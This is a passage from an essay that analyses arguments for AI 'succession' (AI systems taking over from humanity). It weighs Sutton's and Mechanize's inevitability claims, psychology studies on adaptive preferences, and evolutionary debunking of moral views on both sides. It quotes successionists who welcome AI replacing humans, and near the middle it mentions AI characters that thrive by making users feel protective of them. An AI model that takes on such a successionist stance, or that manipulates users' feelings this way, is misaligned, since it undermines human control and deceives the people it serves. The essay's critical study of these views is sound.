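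The first step also requires more agreement than opponents of succession need. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those countries don't agree on how to run the world, but they only had to agree about the chemicals.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, in large part because they are more intelligent. But among humans, power goes to people who inherit it, win elections or command armies, and they are seldom the cleverest. A very intelligent AI system might likewise work for its owner and add to the owner's power. Sutton's step holds only if AI systems have goals of their own and can keep what they gain. Sutton finds this natural. He told Patel that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence", but someone else can choose a system's goal.

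Up to this point Sutton is making a prediction, which he says leaves room for good and bad outcomes. Patel accepts all four steps. Sutton then says, "I do encourage people to think positively about it." This is advice about how to feel, and the four steps don't support it. Sutton offers other reasons for it, such as pride in what we have made and the thought that success would be a triumph after thousands of years of people trying to understand their own minds. Those reasons would be just as strong or weak if we could easily prevent succession.

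In a speech summarised in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton made the same move when he concluded from the four claims that we should embrace AI.

### The stream and the valley

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, use the history of technology to argue for inevitability. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, the start-up that promises to replace all human labour. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

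Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often more than once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies that have never met also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had been developing separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

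Barnett and colleagues know that countries have held back some technologies. They say this is easy when there is a good substitute, as coal and gas are for nuclear power. (The chemicals restricted by the ozone treaty had substitutes too.) They think the real test is a technology that does something nothing else can. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. Another is strong encryption, which the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s, but the attempt collapsed within five years. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence.

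This is a decent argument that somebody will build very capable AI if it is possible and useful, but a weaker one that nobody can control what happens next. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later there are nine. Inventions also don't determine who rules. North and South Korea have had much the same science to draw on but ended up with very different governments.

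The essay is also about jobs, not succession. Machines could do all the work while people still made the decisions, though people might find it harder to insist on this if nobody needed their work. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* still quotes the essay as an example of how talk of inevitability makes human obsolescence "seem like destiny rather than defeat".

Barnett and colleagues argue separately that full automation would be good. They expect it to bring medical cures, an unprecedented age of invention and perhaps an end to chronic pain. So they don't infer that automation is good from the claim that it is coming, although they end by saying that nothing much can stop it and that "We should be glad." Below that, they invite software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable".

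The job advertisement makes sense only if timing matters. Someone who dies of cancer in 2035 gets nothing from a cure in 2040, so Barnett and colleagues have good reason to care about a few years. But a few years must also matter to people who expect the result to be bad, so they may have good reason to spend their careers delaying it, even if it is inevitable.

*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, rejects the idea that technology leaves us no choice and argues that we can still develop some technologies ahead of others. It opens with a line attributed to Albert Camus, that people who lack courage "will always find a philosophy to justify it". This is also a debunking argument, but the quotation does not show that Barnett and colleagues lack courage.

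### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

In Aesop's fable, a fox tries to reach some grapes, fails, and decides they were sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what people think they can get. Elster distinguished this unnoticed change from deliberately training yourself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

Psychologists call the opposite change a "sweet lemon", in which people start to like something unwelcome because they expect to get it. Resignation to AI could involve both changes. People could come to disparage human self-authorship because they expect to lose it, and Faggella has called "dumb apes forever" a "dumbass ending for earth life". They could also come to like the idea of AI successors because they expect them anyway.

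If someone approves of succession because they are resigned to the competition, their approval comes from an off-track process. They would have come to like any future they thought they couldn't avoid, including a terrible one.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people do this. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a win for Al Gore by 51% to 43% to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. Participants then rated how desirable it would be for each candidate to become president.

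Republicans liked both Bush and Gore more when each seemed likelier to win. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed likelier to lose. They also liked Bush slightly more when he seemed likelier to win, but this change fell just short of statistical significance. The 88 people who supported neither party showed no reliable change, which suggests that people adjust their opinion of a candidate to his chances only when they care about the result.

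In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees. They rated a very large change as more desirable when it was likelier, whether it was a cut or an increase. When the change was small, the odds made no difference. But the students always preferred a cut to an increase, and in the election study, which party people supported mattered far more than the forecast. Expecting something made people like it a bit better but didn't turn opponents into supporters.

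Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that students' support for a change depended on whether they thought it was certain. They told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some students read nothing else, some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and the rest read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who had read only the experts' view, those who thought the change was certain favoured it more, and those who thought it was only likely favoured it less. Both differences were due to students who drove often.

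The researchers then asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought the ban was certain cared less about being able to use their phones. Those who read that there was even a small chance officials would vote it down cared more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

This is hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which an 80% chance of a large increase was enough to make it look better. Perhaps people resist losing a freedom more than losing money. Humanity's control of its future is a very large freedom, so these results suggest that people who think succession is likely will resist it, and only those who think it is certain will come to accept it. It may therefore matter a lot that Sutton calls succession "inevitable" rather than 66% likely.

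### After the fact

Kristin Laurin, the lead researcher on the driving studies, later looked at what happens when an expected change actually arrives. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) describes three field studies, one of which she had preregistered, meaning that she had committed to a plan in advance. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the numbers:

| Change | People surveyed | Result |
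|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles (2014) | 29 the day before, 50 in the following week | More positive about the ban afterwards |
| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on patios (2015) | 127 smokers two days before, 121 two days after | Played down how much they used to smoke in those places |
| Donald Trump's inauguration (2017) | 621 Americans, in December, mid-January and the three days after it | Nearly twice as likely to become more positive as more negative |

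Attitudes to Trump improved even among people who said that they had learned nothing new about him and who disapproved of how he had handled the inauguration. This suggests that people weren't simply finding the changes less bad than they had feared. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin thinks attitudes shift when people sense that something has become real and that they can't escape it.

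Succession hasn't become real in this way, so the boost that Laurin found can't explain why anyone wants it now. The boost would matter more if AI systems did take over, because we should then expect some people to tell pollsters a week later that it wasn't so bad, however badly it was going.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Brexit and Trump* (2022), Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears surveyed 313 British voters within two weeks of the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and 289 American voters two to three weeks after Trump's election. In both countries, the losing voters had not embraced the result, and the gap between them and the winners was very large. But the researchers didn't survey these people before the votes, so the losers might have softened slightly and still disliked the result intensely. That would fit Kay's findings quite well. The researchers also favour a rival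 theory, in which people support whatever serves their group.

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to directly replicate the 2002 experiments or Laurin's field studies. Kay and colleagues built partly on cognitive dissonance theory, and the large replication of a classic dissonance experiment failed, as Sleegers discusses. So the sour-grapes effect is plausible and has some experimental support, but it is probably modest and may depend on whether people think they have already lost.

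### Believing in inevitability because it suits you

Suppose a survey found that people who think succession is inevitable also tend to think it would be good. They might like it because they are resigned to it, as a debunker might say, or they might expect it because they want it. Kay and colleagues review older studies in which people rated future events, or the 1980 presidential candidates, for both likelihood and desirability. The two ratings correlated at about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations don't show which belief came first, so Kay and colleagues had to run experiments that gave people different forecasts.

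People can also believe in inevitability because it lets them stop trying. The essay *Overly convenient clusters* points out that the fox might have got the grapes with a ladder or a hook. Once the fox wants to give up, it is tempted to conclude that no ladder would have been long enough. An AI researcher who wants to keep a well-paid job has a similar reason to believe that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Many of the researchers Jasmine Sun interviewed said they believed this. In that case, the forecast itself needs debunking before we consider the approval.

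### Can anyone restrain the competition?

The forecast could be convenient and still be correct, so we have to check it against what companies and governments have done. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying that people might misuse it. If competition left companies no choice, OpenAI would have released it at once. But OpenAI did release the full model that November, and it had far fewer rivals then than it has now.

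Rival companies have also accepted the same rules, which fatalists tend to say won't happen. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models internally and with outside experts before release, and share information about the risks. But the commitments were voluntary, all seven companies are American, and companies can test whether a model is dangerous without considering whether anyone should build a more powerful one.

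The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The act bans some uses of AI and requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. These rules are binding, but they don't limit how capable AI may become, so Barnett and colleagues could fairly call them one more barrier in the stream.

Even strict laws in America and Europe might not delay AI for long. Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download and build on, so developers elsewhere could carry on even if the American companies all stopped tomorrow. Those developers might slow down once they had nobody to follow, but it would be rash to count on that. The United States would probably need an agreement with China to hold AI back for years.

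Companies can delay a product, and governments can try to set limits, but nobody has yet shown that they can hold back the whole field. Continued rapid progress is therefore likely, but succession isn't certain, since people could build far more capable AI and still refuse to let it take charge. Sutton seems to accept that choices matter. At the 2023 conference that Rifat describes, the speakers agreed that history has had many unexpected setbacks, and that culture and individual decisions can make a difference.

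### What a forecast can change

If the forecast is right and AI will take over no matter what we do, it would be reasonable to change our plans. A farmer who expects a drought plants different crops, but still wants rain. Similarly, someone who expects succession without wanting it might stop campaigning against AI and work on making the successors kind, or on protecting the people who will have to live under them.

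The forecast gives no reason to think succession would be good. Sutton's four steps would lead to cruel successors as surely as to kind ones, so learning that they are true shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which we will get, or of how good either would be.

The forecast gives some support to the other part of successionism, the claim that people shouldn't resist. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and a hopeless fight can do a lot of harm. But this argument holds only if resistance would achieve nothing. Sutton says the outcome could be good or bad, so there is still something worth fighting over, and even a delay would give people longer to work out how to make it good.

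A kinder reading of Sutton's advice to think positively is that if something is going to happen anyway, it may be healthier to look for the good in it. A person could do this knowingly, like Elster's Stoic. Laurin and colleagues begin their paper with the serenity prayer, which asks for the serenity to accept what we can't change. But people can accept a diagnosis serenely without thinking the illness is good.

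Patel told Sutton that he would want to steer AI so that the change is good for humans. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but said we should be modest about this because our control is limited, and we can do much more about our own lives and families than about the universe. He warned against feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first. He also thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way we want, since other people will want something different and we will end up fighting them.

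Some of this is sensible. Most people would do more good by looking after their families than by planning the next million years. But the point about entitlement is a moral claim, and the forecast doesn't support it. Being unable to control distant galaxies has no bearing on whether we have a right to run our own affairs.

Modesty also counts against building a successor, because building one means choosing the future for everybody. Someone unsure how the future should go has good reason to keep the decision open.

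### If the race could be stopped

If people approve of succession because they think it is unavoidable, they should approve of it less when it starts to look avoidable. Researchers could test this much as Kay and colleagues did. They could ask AI developers how likely succession is and how good it would be, give half of them the best evidence that countries can restrain AI and the other half the best evidence that they can't, then ask both questions again. If developers approve mainly out of resignation, approval should fall in the group that read that restraint is possible. If that group now thinks succession is less likely but approves of it just as much, they must approve for some other reason.

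The evidence should be about whether restraint would work, such as whether inspectors could detect secret training runs. Evidence about how popular restraint is might lead people to change their answers just to agree with everyone else.

A real treaty ending the race to build AI would be a better test. People who were only resigned to the race should be relieved, while people who wanted AI to inherit the future should be dismayed. Critch's estimates suggest that both groups exist, since some AI professionals accept human extinction because they expect AI to be fitter for survival, and others because they expect it to be morally better. The first group might well change their minds if humans seemed to have a better chance against AI.

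Sutton probably wouldn't be relieved if the competition stopped. In Shanghai he argued that "decentralized cooperation" is more robust than a common purpose, so he doesn't seem to regret that humanity has no unified point of view. Barnett and colleagues would presumably be disappointed, since they want the cures sooner. Faggella's campaign for a worthy successor would make little sense if he thought we had no say in what comes after us.

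## Can the same debunking be turned on people who want humans to stay in charge?

People who oppose succession have motives too, since they are human and stand to lose by it. Kahane points out that a belief and its denial may both have debunking explanations, and that discrediting one doesn't justify the other. At most, it makes the other look better by comparison. So a critic who proved that successionists believe what suits them would still have to ask whether the wish for humans to shape their own future can be debunked in the same way.

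### How successionists explain their critics

Successionists already use debunking arguments. When Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, the charge was partly moral, but it also implied that Musk sides with humans because he is human. Someone who would back humans against any rival, however wise or kind, isn't responding to the rival's qualities.

Sutton's warning against feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first can work in a similar way. He offers it as moral advice, but it also suggests that opponents of succession mistake humanity's long time in charge for a right to stay in charge.

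In a 2025 Vox interview quoted by Tech Policy Press, Jaron Lanier said that some of the people in AI who would welcome a future without humans don't want a "bio baby" because they worry that having one would make them feel attached to the biological world. He said they think it is much more important to be committed to the AI of the future, and that some conclude that having human babies is "fundamentally unethical".

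This treats parenthood as an off-track process, because a baby would make you side with humanity whether or not humanity deserved it. Having a child certainly changes what people care about. But a judge who declines a case about her own family is avoiding a bias, while a man who won't read a newspaper in case it changes his mind is avoiding evidence. Whether refusing to have a baby is more like the first or the second depends on whether parents learn something about the value of human life or are merely besotted. The people Lanier describes have assumed the answer. (Lanier's account is second-hand and gives no numbers, so it would be unfair to suppose that many successionists reason like this.)

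### Four explanations and their counterparts

A debunker could offer at least four explanations for the wish to keep humans in charge. Each resembles an explanation that critics offer for successionism.

| Why people might want humans in charge | Counterpart among successionists |
|---|---|
| Loyalty to their own kind, which evolution favoured | Parental pride in machines that humans have made |
| Status, since humans are on top now and would lose their place | Prestige from building whatever takes over |
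| A need for control, since it is frightening to depend on a power you can't overrule | Resignation, since it is a relief to stop fighting something that seems unstoppable |
| Religious inheritance, since Genesis has God give humans dominion over other creatures | Faith in progress, with machines as the next stage of a cosmic plan |

Similar motives could bias both sides. Loyalty to humanity and fondness for our machines may even draw on the same instincts for looking after children. People who warn about AI can also gain status among their friends, and it is flattering to think you are one of the few who can see the danger.

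But these explanations only sketch a causal premise, and they don't fit everyone. An atheist with a low-status job and little urge to control anything can still want humanity to decide its own future. That rules out three of the explanations for this person but leaves loyalty to humankind, which is hard to rule out for anybody.

### The exchange under Kulveit's essay

Jan Kulveit faced this objection after publishing *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented that someone could write an essay with pretty similar arguments about AI safety. Ngo agreed that ideas can spread for reasons unrelated to their truth, but thought it bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate posts. The first would explain how ideologies spread, in terms both sides could accept. The second would argue against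 successionism, and only the third would explain why it spreads.

Ngo also called the essay a new weapon in a fight where each side already explains away the other's views as psychological, and said it was more sophisticated than calling doomers neurotic. Ngo admitted doing something similar in a post about "wokeness", and had become reluctant to send that post to people who might not share its politics.

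A critic could easily write the same kind of essay about AI safety, arguing that people who have spent years warning of a catastrophe want to believe those years were well spent. If the danger turned out to be small, they would have worried their friends and given up good jobs for nothing. The critic could add that this puts pressure on them to find new reasons for alarm whenever an old one fails. All of this could be true of someone who is also right about the danger.

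Kulveit accepted much of this in reply. Kulveit had "somewhat overlapping concerns" about the ideas around AI doom, and had notes for a post about them, but thought other writers had already covered the subject for the same readers. Kulveit was less sure about the neutral version, because readers of an abstract account tend to wonder what the point is. Kulveit also thought any example would have annoyed somebody, since explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is", but conceded that several examples would have been better than one.

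The remark that such an explanation weakens almost any ideology is awkward for a debunker, because the explanation presumably weakens true ideologies too. A reader who gives up successionism after reading Kulveit's essay might also have given up a sound belief after reading a similar essay about it.

Kulveit gave another commenter a further reason for singling out successionism. Questions about value and the far future are so hard, Kulveit said, that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so they tend to adopt whatever fits the beliefs they already hold. That applies just as much to people who want humans to stay in charge. Kulveit added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism in the essay, and that competent ones see clear mistakes in the reasons for them. This is a better reason for treating the two sides differently, but it is a claim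 about the quality of the arguments, which is what Ngo wanted to discuss first.

### Anyone can look biased

Scott Alexander (2019), in *Caution On Bias Arguments*, explains why it is so easy to find a matching bias for the other side. A liberal could attribute the opinions of Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, to conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, while a conservative could attribute the same opinions to liberal bias because he is also a college-educated atheist Jew living near San Francisco.

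Debunking gets even easier if you can make up the bias. Alexander imagines someone who says that people oppose a moon colony because of "hidebound Luddite-ism". The phrase may only be a rude name for opposing the colony, even though it sounds like an explanation. "Human chauvinism" and "hatred of humanity" are often used the same way in arguments about AI.

People also tend to notice only the biases that hurt their own side. Alexander describes a study in which experimenters showed a video about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that they had tried to make neutral. Pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers each thought it favoured the other side.

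It is harder to say whether having more at stake makes someone a worse judge. When a plumber and a teacher argue about cutting teachers' pay, the teacher has more to lose but probably knows more about teaching. Alexander then imagines King Edward arguing with a Jew about whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has far more at stake, and it would be appalling to discount his opinion for that reason. But a tobacco executive also has more at stake than a scientist in an argument about whether cigarettes are dangerous, and few of us would trust the executive more. Alexander can't find a clear principle that covers all these cases, and suspects that most people apply whichever principle helps their side.

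A reader's comment under the essay suggests separating some of these cases by whether the question is one of fact or of what to do. The executive's losses have no bearing on whether cigarettes are dangerous. But when the question is whether to expel people, the harm to them is itself a reason against doing it.

Succession raises both kinds of question. If billions of people would hate to lose control of their future, that counts against taking it from them, even if evolution explains why they would hate it. Other considerations might outweigh this objection, but a successionist can't dismiss it as bias. But people's dread of being ruled by AI is very weak evidence of how well AI would rule.

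Alexander does think it is fair to point out some biases, including surprising ones, such as when a drug's maker ran the study showing that the drug works. Readers of the essay by Barnett and his co-founders, which calls the automation of all work inevitable, may well want to know that their company sells automation. The bias of people who want humans to stay in charge is not surprising, because everyone already knows they are human.

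Pointing out a bias is also fair if you can measure it or turn to a less biased source. Nobody has measured the biases on either side of this dispute, and a neutral referee would be hard to find, since neither humans nor AI systems would be neutral. Kulveit notes that developers need their systems to appear harmless and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Where nobody moderates them, the AI characters that do best claim consciousness or make users feel protective. We would have to wonder which of these pressures had produced an AI system's answer about succession.

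### What it takes to discount an opponent

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examines several ways of concluding that an opponent is biased. The crudest is to reason that I am right and you disagree, even though you are as clever and well informed as I am, so you must be biased. Anyone could use this argument to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. Calling people biased is more reasonable when they resist overwhelming evidence, as members of the Flat Earth Society do, but neither side has such evidence about who should decide the future.

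Ballantyne thinks it is more promising to point to something that tends to distort judgment, and borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a high-school music contest, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances.

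But suppose the father is a professional contest judge, with special training in not favouring his own students. Then you can't dismiss him so quickly. Ballantyne calls this training an "enlightening" factor because it offsets the bias. To discount an opponent, you need good reason to think that a factor distorts this kind of judgment, that it applies to this person, and that nothing offsets it. You also need to have looked properly for offsetting factors. People rarely look for them, because they expect those who disagree with them to be biased and search for signs of bias instead.

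Speciesism doesn't easily explain why a vegan who has spent years taking animals' interests seriously still wants humans to decide humanity's future. A builder's desire for glory is an equally weak explanation for the views of a successionist who has never worked in AI and has lost friends over the position.

The biasing factor also mustn't apply to the accuser, or the argument will "explode in our hands", as Ballantyne puts it. Page is as human as Musk, so if being human distorts people's judgment about humanity, it distorts both men's and can't by itself explain why they disagreed. A successionist could reply that this bias pushes towards humans, so anyone who sides with AI has overcome it. That may be so, but people can also overcorrect, as when a teacher anxious not to favour her own daughter marks her too harshly.

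Some thinkers skip all this and judge that they are less biased than their opponents. Ballantyne's example is the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who admits that saying so may make him sound like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne compares people in this position to a pilot flying at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can ruin her reasoning without her noticing, so she needs an oxygen detector and can't rely on rechecking her fuel calculations.

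### The bias blind spot

Ballantyne thinks most of us are like the pilot because of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in ourselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross first studied it in 2002. Their participants read short descriptions of biases, such as the self-serving bias, and rated how prone they and other people were to each. Depending on the study, the other people were the average American, classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Participants rated themselves as less biased than the others. A later team replicated the effect in preregistered experiments.

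Ballantyne blames three things for this. First, we judge other people by their behaviour but judge ourselves by looking inward, which usually doesn't reveal our biases. Second, we like to think well of ourselves. Third, we assume we see the world as it is, so we think anyone who sees it differently must be ignorant or biased. In one study he cites, students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more self-interested than students who agreed with it did.

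But the way researchers ask the question may produce part of the effect. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) compared three explanations in two experiments with 1,057 people. The first was that people with a large blind spot really are less biased than others, and the second was that people rely too much on introspection. The third was that participants are being cooperative. The researchers have just told them that people in general show some bias, so they accept this and rate the average person as biased, but they have been told nothing about themselves in particular.

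In the first experiment, 653 American and Canadian adults each rated themselves and the average respondent on seven of 14 biases, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). They gave themselves 4.20 on average and the average respondent 4.73, and there was a gap for all 14 biases. Mandel and colleagues then told them that most people rate themselves as better than average, and asked how they would score on the most objective measures available. 58% still said that their scores would match the ratings they had given themselves.

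If participants were taking the researchers' word about other people, their ratings of others should vary less than their ratings of themselves, and should mostly be high. Ratings of others did vary less for every bias, and 74% of participants put others above the middle of the scale on average, while only about 50% put themselves there. Across both experiments, this third explanation had the most support.

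People reliably rate themselves as less biased than others, but this may be weaker evidence about self-knowledge than Ballantyne assumed. His advice doesn't depend on that assumption. A pilot would need the oxygen detector even if she were no worse at noticing the problem in herself than in her co-pilot. Likewise, neither successionists nor their opponents can rule out their own bias just by rechecking their arguments.

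They could look harder at the other side's arguments. Alexander suspects that he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and seeks out good communist arguments. Psychologists similarly recommend arguing against your own first judgment. Ballantyne warns that this can backfire, because the more opposing arguments people try to come up with, the surer they often become of their original view.

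### The reversal test

People tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have, which is known as status quo bias, and at present humans are in charge. There is a better check for this bias, the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006.

Someone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent may also think it would be bad to make them less intelligent. If so, they must believe that human intelligence is already at or near the best level. This might be true, but it would be quite a coincidence, so they need to explain why. If they can't, we should suspect that they simply like things as they are.

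We can apply the same test to the number of important decisions that AI systems make, by asking people who don't want AI to make more of them whether it should make fewer. Many opponents of succession would pass the test by saying yes, and might start with decisions about what people see on social media and who gets a loan. Those who would object to a change in either direction have more to explain. They may be able to do so, since AI could be good at some decisions and bad at others, and people may have first handed over the ones it is good at.

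Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs and risks of a change can justify leaving things alone, even when the new arrangement would be better in itself. This matters a great deal for succession, because people couldn't undo it. Someone who refuses to make an irreversible change until they know more may have no particular preference for the status quo.

We can also test for status quo bias by imagining that AI systems have run the world well for 500 years and that humans could now take over for good. Someone who would leave the AIs in charge in that world, but wants humans to stay in charge in ours, may just be attached to what they are used to or wary of upheaval. Someone who wants humans in charge in both worlds doesn't have status quo bias. But their consistency might be because of loyalty to their own species, so passing the test doesn't show that their wish is justified.

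Successionists want a very large change, so they will usually pass the test. Passing does them little credit, because people moved by pride in their work or faith in progress would pass just as easily. To detect people who side with whatever is coming next, we could reverse the trend instead. We could ask them to imagine that the AIs in that other world were steadily losing power to humans, and that nobody could see a way to stop it. A successionist who would tell the AIs to accept this gracefully is siding with the winner. One who would tell them to resist must think that AI would do a better job than humans, and we can ask why.

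## Do the two debunkings cancel, or does one side lose more?

When both sides of a dispute have suspicious motives, the two debunkings cancel only if the motives do equal damage. Successionists might lose more of their support than their opponents do, or the reverse, and several differences between the two sides could decide which.

### Who gains

Someone who builds AI can gain fame and a clear conscience from the idea that succession would be good. A retired bus driver who wants humans to stay in charge gains neither from that view. It seems natural to trust the bus driver more, as we trust a customer's opinion of a car over the salesman's.

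A successionist can reply that the bus driver has a stake too, because every human belongs to the species that now runs things. A bias that everyone shares is also harder to notice than one that affects a few thousand people in one industry.

But a large stake doesn't always strongly affect what people believe. The bus driver's share of humanity's control is about one eight-billionth, while the builder thinks about her career every day. Then again, football fans care intensely about results they gain nothing from, and loyalty to humanity may work the same way.

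The builder also has less to gain from succession than it seems. She can have her salary and fame if people stay in charge of the AI she builds. If AI takes over, she loses her say along with everyone else, and if humans die out, she could lose her life too. We usually give extra credit to people who speak against their own interest. Successionists can claim some of that credit, and so can a researcher who gives up a well-paid AI job to campaign against successionists.

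### How many people agree

Nobody has surveyed the public on whether humans should stay in charge of their future, but suppose most people want that. If farmers, nuns and programmers all agree, their agreement looks like good evidence for their view, because they have little in common that could mislead them all. Successionists, by contrast, mostly come from one industry and read the same things.

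But they still share human nature, and as Parfit pointed out about our attitudes to time, people's agreement is not evidence if evolution would have made everyone agree anyway.

An invented example shows how much a shared cause matters. Let H again be the claim that a well-made AI successor would be a better heir than humanity. Ten people all reject H. Thinking clearly, each would reject it with probability 0.8 if it were false and 0.2 if it were true. But each also has a separate 50% chance of having been swayed by a private motive, which would make them reject H either way. Their agreement should still move someone from 50% to 98% confidence that H is false.

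Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a single cause swayed all ten. Then their agreement should raise that person's confidence only from 50% to 53%. Ten people thinking for themselves would seldom all agree, whether or not H is true, so their agreement suggests that the shared cause swayed them.

Some people favor succession, which shows that evolution doesn't force people to side with humans. Kahane points out that values vary so much between and within cultures that evolution can't straightforwardly explain them all. The popularity of the wish to keep humans in charge would count for more if researchers found that people held it for different reasons, and that it survived in cultures with very different ideas about humanity's place in the world. Without such findings, its popularity gives opponents of succession an advantage, but we don't know how large.

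### Can impartial principles escape?

*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, by the utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), is the most ambitious attempt to show that evolution discredits one side more than the other, though it is not about AI. It takes up a problem from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that reason equally supports egoism, which tells each of us to pursue our own good, and universal benevolence, which tells us to give everyone's good the same weight as our own. Sidgwick could find no way to choose between them when they conflicted.

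De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution debunks partial moral principles but not the impartial one. Natural selection easily explains why we favour ourselves and our families, since creatures that did so left more descendants, but it doesn't easily explain why anyone would think a stranger's good matters as much as their own child's. They add that thinkers in several cultures arrived at impartial principles independently, as we would expect if they had used reason to reach them.

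If they are right, debunking seems to weaken the utilitarian successionists' position less than their opponents'. The successionists' concern for wellbeing is impartial between species, while their opponents' loyalty to humans looks like family loyalty on a larger scale.

But natural selection favoured care for relatives and neighbours, not for eight billion strangers. Someone in Belgium who wants Mongolian herders to keep their say in the future has gone far beyond the loyalties that helped our ancestors reproduce. If going beyond evolved loyalties protects a belief from debunking, it gives this person's belief some protection too.

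Impartiality may not protect either belief. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his yard is nothing special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. The critic is consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it doesn't help. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for the people near us, we can't rescue that concern by extending it to everyone.

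Utilitarians can answer that they grasp the impartial principle directly, by reason, and don't derive it from family feeling. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, thinks this kind of answer could work. He argues that evolution threatens moral beliefs that depend on feelings or other intermediate mental states, but needn't threaten belief in a truth we can "just see". But many people would say they can just see that parents owe more to their own children.

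Another difficulty is that universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Utilitarians usually answer that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but Kahane (2014) argues in *Evolution and Impartiality* that few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution than the belief that pain is bad. He quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, it discredits this one, and without an account of what is good, the impartial principle can't guide our actions.

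Königs (2022), in *Problems for Moral Debunkers*, finds it convincing that evolution can't explain the impartial principle. But a utilitarian who uses evolution to debunk everyone else's intuitions also needs beliefs about wellbeing, and evolution explains those very well. Königs calls this the backfiring problem.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that we know pain directly. They imagine an experiment in which hypnosis gives people a headache whenever they see a certain word. When the participants learn what caused their headaches, they don't decide that the headaches weren't so bad. Königs answers that the hypnosis explains why the participants were in pain, whereas the debunker wants to explain why people judge pain to be bad, which is different from knowing that they are in pain.

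They also reply that pain makes us avoid it whether or not we believe it is bad, so evolution had no need to give us that belief. Königs thinks the belief could still have been useful as an extra push. We love our children, for example, and also believe that we ought to look after them. And believing that my brother's pain is bad for him might lead me to treat his wound, which my own pain wouldn't make me do.

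Switching from pleasure to preferences doesn't obviously help. Many philosophers say that what is good for you is what you would want if you were well informed, and Königs suggests that evolution could explain this belief too. An animal that considers whether it would still want some berries if it knew how they affected its stomach will do better than one that eats whatever it wants.

Utilitarians could insist that pain is obviously bad, wherever the belief came from. That is very plausible, but other people can then insist that their loyalties are obviously justified. Kahane concludes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer can't reject partiality because of its evolutionary origin and still keep the belief that suffering is bad, since the same argument would discredit both. If they reply that a strong enough conviction can be justified despite its origin, partiality may be justified too.

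In a more recent reply, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp (2025) points out that pure egoism escapes evolutionary debunking just as impartiality does, because evolution favoured people who cared about themselves and their relatives, not people who cared only about themselves. He also doubts that so many traditions converged on the utilitarian principle, because the benevolence they teach mostly depends on people's roles and on returning favours.

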